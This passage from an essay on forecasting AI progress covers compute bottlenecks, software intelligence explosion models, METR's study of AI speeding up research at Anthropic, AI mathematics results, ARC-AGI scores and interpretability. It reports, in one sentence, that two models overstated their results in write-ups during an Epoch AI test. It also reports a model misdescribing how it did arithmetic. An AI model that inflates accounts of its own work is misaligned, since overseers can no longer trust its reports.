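On the same public index, o3 scored about 18 points above the first version of GPT-4o. At Llama 3.1's average rate of about 7 points per tenfold increase in compute, gaining 18 points from compute alone would take roughly 350 times as much. This comparison is rough, because Meta used its largest model to improve the smaller ones, which understates the benefits of size, and because the tests may not separate strong models well. Even so, a company that kept its methods unchanged in 2024 would have fallen far behind one that taught its models to reason.

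A weaker claim is that compute is enough because it pays for the search for better methods. This is closer to what Moravec and Sutton believed, and Kaplan's account of research compute supports it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for the search, which he takes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

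Labour here can be human or AI. Ten times the compute with the same labour makes progress about 2.8 times (10^0.45) as fast, while ten times as much of both makes it ten times as fast. With no labour there is no progress, however much compute there is. The equation shows why researchers and chips are each of little use without the other, though its exponents are assumptions and Tadepalli says his main conclusions don't depend on this particular equation.

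Meta's experience is evidence against the view that the search succeeds automatically once somebody pays for it, and so is OpenAI's, if gw is right. OpenAI had some of the largest computers in the world throughout 2024 and 2025, but its pretraining hardly improved. The methods did come eventually, which is encouraging for anyone who thinks enough compute will lead to whatever is needed. But a forecaster who had known exactly how many chips OpenAI would own each year would still have predicted too low a loss for two years, and then too high a loss. The record also covers only improvements to a kind of system that already worked, so it can't show that the search would find a different kind if human-level AI turned out to need one.

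Some amount of compute is obviously necessary. The developers with the best models all have enormous computers, and even Anthropic's comparatively cheap models either took hundreds of times as much compute as GPT-3 or were trained by a company with the research hardware to make them cheap. But the evidence undermines any fixed number for how much is needed. A threshold that only three companies could reach this year may be within reach of dozens a few years later, once the methods spread. backslashN worries about how this affects proposals for international agreements to monitor large computing clusters. One of them, Plan A, would let developers publish their algorithms, on the reasoning that inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to use them dangerously. If the best models need less than 10^26 FLOP and the requirement keeps falling, the inspectors would have to watch smaller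 clusters each year.

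## Whether algorithms can keep improving on fixed hardware

The compute needed for a given ability keeps falling because researchers find better methods. Until recently, nearly all of those researchers were people, and their employers gave them more chips every year. If AI systems could do the same research without extra chips, compute would stop being a separate condition for superhuman AI. Once a company had enough hardware to build and run AI that can do its researchers' work, it could reach superhuman AI through better algorithms. But if each round of improvement needs more or bigger experiments, compute will continue to limit progress, and forecasters can keep using the supply of chips to predict when superhuman AI will arrive.

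### The feedback loop

The research group Forethought has made the most detailed case for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster while the amount of hardware stays about the same. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each AI researcher needs, so the same chips can run more of them, and the larger workforce finds the next improvement sooner.

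Ideas also get harder to find, which works against the loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data as examples. A developer can make each of those gains only once.

Forecasters describe the balance with a number called r, which is how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Suppose AI does all the research, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months:

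- If r is 2, the next doubling takes about 1.4 times as much research. The workforce has doubled, so it needs only 8.5 months. The one after that needs 6, and progress keeps accelerating.
- If r is 0.5, the next doubling takes four times as much research. Even twice the workforce needs 24 months for it, and then 48 for the one after.

Once AI does the research, software progress on fixed hardware accelerates if r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, is above 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates a roughly 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

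### The need for experiments

The main objection to the example above is that researchers are not the only input that matters. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a sceptic's version of this objection before answering it. In that version, researchers can't tell which training methods work just by thinking, so they have to run experiments, which take compute. AI researchers could use a fixed stock of chips more cleverly, but only up to a point. After that, harder ideas would need more experiments than the chips could run, and progress would slow.

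Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, turn the disagreement into an equation:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is research compute, and θ is a constant. L is the number of researchers, counting both the human staff and as many AI copies as the company's chips can run. The number of copies rises in proportion to A.

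The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the next improvement. If φ is 0.5, a given research effort produces half the percentage improvement once algorithms are four times as good. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.8, doubling the research effort makes progress 1.74 times as fast.

The dispute is about F, which combines compute and researchers into research effort:

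F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of the other. A taxi firm whose cars are all on the road gains nothing from another driver, so its elasticity is about zero. A farmer can replace most hand weeding with weedkiller, so the elasticity is high. Economists call two inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

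Suppose compute and researchers have equal weight, and a company adds researchers without adding any compute for experiments. Its research effort rises by these factors:

| Elasticity (σ) | Twice the researchers | 100 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 35 | no limit |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
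| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling the number of researchers has nearly the same effect at every elasticity from 0.5 to 2.58. The differences become large only when the workforce grows a hundredfold or more, as it would in an intelligence explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then work out when the growth of A becomes explosive on fixed hardware:

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion | With φ = 0.5, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 |
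|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.5, so no explosion |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 | 0.9, so no explosion |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.3, so an explosion |

If compute and researchers are complements, fixed compute caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then explode only if ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because it would mean a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI.

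### How high the ceiling might be

Writers at Epoch AI argued against an explosion using an elasticity of 0.7 from studies of US manufacturing. Forethought calculates that, with that elasticity, even unlimited AI researchers would speed up progress only about sixfold. Other estimates from across the economy imply ceilings of 2 to 100 times the present speed.

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's reply, thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is doubtful. His main reasons are:

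- Economists usually estimate elasticities from cases in which the ratio of workers to equipment varies about twofold. As the table shows, a doubling says very little about what a thousandfold increase would do.
- Those estimates cover extra workers, but not workers who are smarter or think faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its typical one.
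- An economy adapts when one input becomes abundant. It might take decades to reorganise factories around a flood of new workers, but fast AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days or weeks.
- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

A sceptic can object to the last reason by saying that only experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs matter. Better algorithms don't allow more of those, because they improve the largest model by the same factor as the experimental ones. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments. He also points out that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, which meant the world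 could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks progress requires a constant number of frontier-scale experiments. It is weaker evidence about fixed hardware, because the experiments kept getting bigger and Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the period's measured progress depended on scale.

Davidson concluded that a shortage of compute would probably not hold back an explosion until its late stages. He tentatively gave a 10% to 40% chance that algorithms alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year. The 60% estimate is for a smaller increase of three years' worth of progress, which is 1,000-fold if effective compute normally grows about tenfold a year.

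### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity directly from how AI companies responded to prices. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute. A company trying to keep its costs down would buy about 28% more compute per employee if the elasticity were 2.58, but only 5% more if it were 0.5.

They collected wages, headcounts, compute prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. That gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They fitted two models:

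- The raw-compute model measures research compute in FLOP. Its estimate of the elasticity is 2.58, so researchers and compute are strong substitutes and an explosion is plausible.
- The frontier-experiments model divides research compute by training compute, to count how many experiments of frontier size a company could run. Its estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible, but the margin of error easily includes zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

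The models disagree because the price of a FLOP fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. If the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth and the largest training run grows 1,000-fold, an experiment of that size costs 100 times as much. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If compute is priced by the FLOP, they shifted towards it as it got cheaper, which suggests they were substituting it for the other input. But if it is priced by the frontier-sized experiment, their growing share of spending went to something that kept getting more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

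Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The data on research compute are especially poor. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of frontier experiments is therefore constant in their data, and they acknowledge that this could make the −0.10 estimate badly wrong. It also inflates the model's fit. The model explains 98% of the variation, but much of that is automatic because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

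The ratio has probably also changed, because Kaplan's figures suggest that Anthropic may now use far more compute for research than for its final training runs. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and some of the wage figures come from job advertisements.

Whitfill and Wu also reran both models with different years, companies and prices. The frontier-experiments estimate stayed between −0.77 and 0.13, while the raw-compute estimate ranged from 0.89 to 2.77. They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 falls below 1, on the complements side, and is too close to 1 to be conclusive. Their more useful result is that the answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from experiments much smaller than those at the frontier.

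### Methods that help only at scale

Methods whose gains depend on scale complicate estimates of r. In an example Davidson gives with invented numbers, a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25. A company that discovered the design while its training runs were small, but measured the gain after scaling up, would record a fourfold improvement and calculate a high r. In a software intelligence explosion, the company couldn't scale up, so the same discovery would improve efficiency much less.

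Davidson accepts that this counts against an explosion but thinks the bias is small as long as companies compare new methods with recent ones. He gives another invented example:

1. In 2025 a company trains its best model on 10^25 FLOP. In 2026 it trains a better one, with newer methods, on 3 × 10^25.
2. From its 2025 scaling curve, the company works out that the old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model. The measured gain is 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3-fold.
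3. To remove the bias, the company trains another model with the 2026 methods on only 10^25 FLOP. It finds that the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this smaller model, so the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold.

He wants companies to publish the gain at fixed compute. In this example, the correction cuts the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter, which would lower an r of 1.3 to just under 1. So even a modest bias could matter a lot if r is close to the dividing line of 1.

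The bias is much bigger in comparisons over many years. In Forethought's comparison of 2017 with 2025, the efficiency gain is 21,400-fold, but only 155-fold if compute stays fixed.

Scale-dependence could also make an explosion more likely. Researchers may find more methods, or more powerful ones, with training runs of 10^32 FLOP than with runs of 10^27. An explosion that began after compute had grown that much could then draw on improvements that today's researchers cannot detect. Forethought leaves open whether scale-dependence makes an explosion more or less likely, which seems right, because nobody has evidence about methods that only work at untried scales.

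### More AI researchers and better ones

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, argues against counting AI researchers as if enough weak ones could replace a strong one. No number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Its author, Karthik Tadepalli, therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of compute produces on the tasks AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

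An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require people become the bottleneck. With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, unlimited AI labour on half the tasks would raise research output about sixfold at most, with all the people moving to the other half. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI researchers must spread themselves over more and more tasks.

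Tadepalli estimates a return for each kind of progress, and both returns have to exceed 1, as r does in the simpler model:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The capability estimate is based on METR's time horizons. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. The efficiency estimate comes from published rates of algorithmic progress, which differ by a factor of ten or more.

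When Tadepalli drew all his inputs at random from their ranges, 49% of the draws produced an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws. The result depended heavily on how fast efficiency was improving, with explosions in none of the slowest fifth of draws and 85% of the fastest fifth. This makes Davidson's proposed measurement especially valuable. If the estimate of 1.07 were as biased as his invented example, correcting it would give about 0.8.

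Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, and he says it cannot show whether a shortage of compute for experiments would stop them. The 49% is therefore not the probability of an explosion. If experiments are a serious bottleneck, that probability is lower than 49%.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, examine what happens if compute does limit the search for algorithms. In their model, time horizons depend on training compute and algorithms, and spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress. Since compute and time horizons grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute. If compute grew half as fast, a time horizon that had been doubling every 7 months would eventually double every 14 months.

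Using OpenAI's projections of its compute, they forecast that AI will reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. But their model rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption, so the forecast is not evidence against one. A slowdown in chip purchases could delay advanced AI by years if algorithmic progress depends on compute, as the model assumes, but it might hardly matter if AI researchers can improve algorithms without more compute.

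### What happens when AI does the research

These models assume that AI can do research well, which people can test directly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that AI can invent such methods.

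In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results.

In November 2026, METR found a similar weakness when it tested public models on skills that AI research requires (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). One task was to design new tests of AI for METR's staff to use. The staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they kept improving quickly on tasks whose answers a program can check.

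Data from real work suggest the same thing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with what OpenAI and Google report about their internal research tasks. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

So AI in 2026 can do much of the work of running an experiment but is still poor at deciding which experiments are worth running. This matters for the argument about substitution because Davidson expects AI researchers to save compute largely through better ideas and experimental design. An AI that only writes and runs experiments faster will use up the available compute sooner. However, these tests are all small, and models are improving so quickly that they may soon overcome the failures seen in July or October.

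### Anthropic's acceleration

Evidence from inside a company looks more favourable to the feedback loop. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) investigates whether AI is already speeding up AI research there. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

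METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, were rising 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 with the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

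Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, the part most relevant to whether compute limits research.

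Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be helping researchers if METR is right:

1. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and σ is 1, labour has to increase by the square of that speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.
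3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that it must now be about 10 times what people alone would supply.

Anthropic employees informally estimated a gain of about 12 times. Kwa (2026) calculated a lower figure from the amount of code they merged. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, which would make each researcher more than twice as productive if the new code was as good as the old.

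Cotra's reasoning can also help estimate the elasticity, σ. Suppose algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast as before, while experiment compute stays on its old trend. That would take about 6 times the labour if σ is 1, and about 11 times if σ is 0.71. If σ is 0.5, no amount of labour would be enough, because the speed-up cannot exceed 2 times. A well-documented 2.5-fold speed-up would therefore rule out the strongest forms of the compute bottleneck.

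Compute for experiments may not have stayed on its old trend. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute, since they have more ideas to test. In the formula he uses, labour has an exponent of 0.55, so if labour and compute both double, labour accounts for only 55% of the resulting increase, measured in logarithms. Applying that to METR's 80% gives AI a share of about 44%, consistent with his conclusion that AI's share was less than half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't show that compute for experiments stayed on trend, because a company can give its researchers far more compute without enlarging its final training runs.

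The speed-up may also have a simpler explanation, which is that Anthropic just adopted large-scale training in reasoning later than OpenAI. If nostalgebraist is right about this, AI assistants needn't have had much to do with the speed-up. Few people credited them with OpenAI's similar jump in 2024. METR's judgment deserves some weight because it has seen evidence the public hasn't, but the published evidence is compatible with either explanation.

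Anthropic's hardware was growing throughout the investigation, so even if AI caused the whole acceleration, that would not show that AI labour could keep speeding up research on a fixed supply of chips.

### A test that could decide

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that experiments are now the best way to make progress on the question. The table of elasticities suggests that such an experiment would have to vary AI labour while holding experiment compute fixed. A company could give AI research teams the same compute budget but between 1 and 100 times the usual amount of AI labour, then measure how much each team improved training efficiency, using Davidson's fixed-compute comparison at the size of the company's best models.

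If 100 times the labour made progress at least 10 times as fast, researchers and compute would be substitutes, or close to the borderline between substitutes and complements, and algorithms could probably keep improving for a long time on existing machines. If progress levelled off at two to four times the original speed, they would be complements, and the supply of chips would still limit progress. A trial that only doubled the labour would hardly distinguish these cases, because progress would speed up by 33% if σ, the elasticity of substitution, were 0.5 and by 47% if it were 2.58.

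The company would also need to vary the size of the experiments. If the methods that AI researchers choose at a thousandth of frontier scale are usually the best at full scale too, the frontier-experiments model is wrong about what research needs. If the rankings often change with scale, adding researchers will mostly produce more candidates that nobody has the compute to check. AI companies already have many of these results, since they test ideas at small scale before every large training run. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) argues for publishing such data.

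## Whether the remaining distance needs new understanding of cognition

AI systems that research algorithms would mostly improve methods that already work. If human-level AI also needs a new insight into how thinking works, these systems could search for years without finding it. People who believe such an insight is needed have often said what AI built without it would be unable to do, and in 2026 AI did several of those things.

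### Mathematics

De Toffoli and Duede list the year's main results in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the subject of one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Retraction Watch reported that in October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

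On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it, after several independently written checkers had accepted it.

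Few people expected the proof so soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a week earlier forecasters had still put it in 2035. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls a dinner guest asking, the night before the announcement, whether a proof was still several years away. In his title, Aaronson mocks critics' 2021 description of language models as parrots that string words together by probability without grasping their meaning.

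In talks in 2023, LeCun gave a mathematical reason to expect failure on long tasks. If each token has a chance e of going wrong, and one wrong token ruins the answer, then an answer of n tokens has a (1 − e)^n chance of being correct, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. By the same formula, if each line had a one-in-a-million chance of error, a 17-million-line proof would be correct about once in 24 million attempts. The formula holds if errors can't be repaired, but Lean rejects faulty steps and the model can then try again, so errors need not accumulate.

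In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that deep learning was hitting a wall and needed help from programs that manipulate symbols. He could fairly count Lean as such help. However, Lean contains the rules of logic, and its designers did not need an account of how mathematicians get ideas to build it.

Marcus has two objections to reading much into these results. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof amazing but doubts that current AI could have done it alone, noting that Alpöge guided the work for months. He seems right about this proof, though the October results needed much less guidance. His second objection is harder to answer. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) writes that OpenAI's system might be a real step toward human-level AI, or might only exploit a field in which a computer can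 check the answers. METR's tests suggest the same limit, since models improve quickly on checkable tasks but still do badly at designing useful research.

The proof is also an incomplete answer to Deutsch, who says that AI needs a theory of how minds create explanations. It establishes that the hypothesis is true, but so far it explains little to anyone. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* offers a 265-page guide, written with AI's help, that still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that a proof nobody understands is not really a proof.

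That is reasonable to want from mathematics, but a poor test of whether the system can do intellectual work. The gap is also narrowing. Within five days, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, had rewritten the 17 million lines as about 76,000.

### Puzzles that practice was not supposed to help with

Chollet designed his ARC-AGI puzzles to test how well AI copes with unfamiliar problems. In 2024 he and others launched a competition, run by the foundation ARC Prize, to find out whether human-level AI needs new ideas.

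| Version | What the system has to do | An early score | Best score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, then apply it to a new grid | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with more complex rules | 24% (best competition entry, 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Play an unfamiliar game without instructions or a stated goal | 0.51% (March 2026) | 100% |

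ARC Prize's *Results* lists the best scores. It took about five years for a model to do well on the first version of the ARC benchmark, about a year on the second, and a little over five months on the third.

Scaling up pretraining alone raised scores on ARC-AGI-1 very little. GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, after developers had enormously increased pretraining over four years. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, or 88% with far more computation per puzzle. Since o3's pretraining loss was almost the same as GPT-4o's, the improvement came mainly from training in reasoning and the computation used on each puzzle.

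Progress on ARC-AGI-2 came largely from what *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls refinement loops. A system proposes a solution, usually a short program, tests it against the examples, and revises it. Chollet deserves some of the credit, because he recommended searching for short programs in 2019. But he recommended it because he doubted that deep learning could solve the tasks, and in the best current systems a language model writes the programs.

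ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test of adaptability. The system sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions, and has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions the system takes on each level with the number people take when they first see the game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May, reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% in July.

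Some of that failure came from the test software, which did not preserve the model's reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and compress it when it grew too long. In one game, models had not got past the first of six levels, and with these settings GPT-5.6 completed all six. ARC Prize now tests models both ways. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives most of these scores:

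| Model | Keeps only the notes it chooses to write | Keeps its earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Zeng, Wang and colleagues, from the company Impossible Research and two universities, got a similar jump in July by changing only the procedure around the model. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, they had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what had happened, and plan by running it. GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95%. This somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the group reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score.

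This procedure is close to what Lake and LeCun said AI needed, a causal model of the world that a system can plan with. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra did much the same without anyone supplying the procedure. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. With its reasoning preserved, it scored 99.9%, and it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. So the cognitive scientists seem to have been right about what a capable system would do, but nobody had to design a part of the network to do it.

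OpenAI has not said how it trained Astra, and may have used many similar games. Chollet and colleagues had warned in January that AI reasoning was still limited by the knowledge covered in a model's training. Training on thousands of invented puzzle games extends that coverage until a new game differs little from those the model has already seen. This would explain the speed of the jump, though the gain would still have come from training rather than from a new theory of cognition.

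Size seems to help too. Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3, while the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5, released nine days earlier, scores 72.4%. ARC Prize may have tested the two models in different setups, so the gap is only suggestive.

AlexNot is the most direct test of ideas from cognitive science on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Case and Danger built the program on the three principles in the title of their paper, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, without a neural network. It scores 13.33% on the public puzzles, about level with the third-placed competition entry of 2025, for $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the 2025 winner, a neural system, it reaches 31.53%. These results are impressive for so little computation and are evidence that the ideas add something. But both scores are far below the 91.25% that won the 2026 competition, and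 Case and Danger do not recommend going back to purely symbolic AI.

### Easy questions that models still get wrong

AI systems' abilities are more uneven than people's. A person who could prove the Riemann hypothesis could also count coffee mugs, but an AI system that could prove it might not be able to. The remaining failures are the best place to look for anything that current methods lack.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people would find easy. In one, the model has to count the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but the average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants. The most consistent model was GPT-6.2 Astra,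 at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

Much of that drop may come from random errors adding up over several questions. Somebody who answers 97% of questions correctly, with errors at random, would get four in a row right only 0.97^4 = 89% of the time. People also miscount when they are tired, so the fair comparison is with how consistent people are on the same questions. Kelly and colleagues also started each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in testing, so they were looking for weak spots.

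Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text. A likely reason is that a model converts the picture into an internal summary before reasoning about it, and reasoning can't recover details the summary leaves out, such as which mugs are steaming.

Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, found a bigger gap with 2,876 visual questions, each of which three people had independently answered correctly. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% when given three tries at each. Counting was worst. These figures exaggerate the overall gap, because Su and colleagues removed questions that models could already answer easily. They are more useful for comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, released less than two months before:

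| Type of question | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 10.7% | 27.5% |
| Finding things that match an abstract description | 15.2% | 48.5% |
| Recognising objects, actions, colours and relations | 38.3% | 66.7% |

A weakness that shrinks this much between two successive models doesn't look like a fundamental barrier, even if counting still needs much improvement. OpenAI attributes Astra to years of work on pretraining and reinforcement learning, so scale and new methods probably both helped. No public evidence suggests that a new theory of human vision contributed.

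### Learning from little, and learning on the job

Lake and colleagues' strongest evidence was that a game-playing network needed hundreds of times as much practice as a person. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra needs less practice than most people. But it has had an enormous amount of training before it starts each game. Chollet's formula counts what a system already knows against it, so he would still consider Astra inefficient.

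Researchers can test learning from few examples separately by starting with an untrained network. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer for an hour and a half on about 1,000 puzzles. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that another small model trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, has since reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. If that model also saw very little data, learning from few examples is improving quickly through ordinary changes to design and training. People would still be well ahead, although they don't come to the puzzles untrained.

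Current models learn on the job mainly by taking notes. The agents in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) try a few moves, then write down the rules they have confirmed, the guesses they have ruled out and any useful scripts. The network's parameters stay fixed during the test games. With one workstation graphics card and nine hours, the system scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. Frieder attributes the result to many choices working together rather than to any single idea.

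Notes work well for rules that a model can put into words. They are probably much less useful for a skill such as judging by eye whether a weld is sound, which people acquire through practice and often can't describe. A worker who could remember previous days only through written notes could do many jobs but would struggle with some. This reliance on notes is perhaps the clearest remaining difference between how models and people learn. It is unknown whether fixing it requires a theory of memory or only a reliable way to keep training a model after release.

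### How well developers understand their models

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained network produces its answers. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another computed the last digit, 5. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The researchers said that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even a short prompt took a person hours to analyse.

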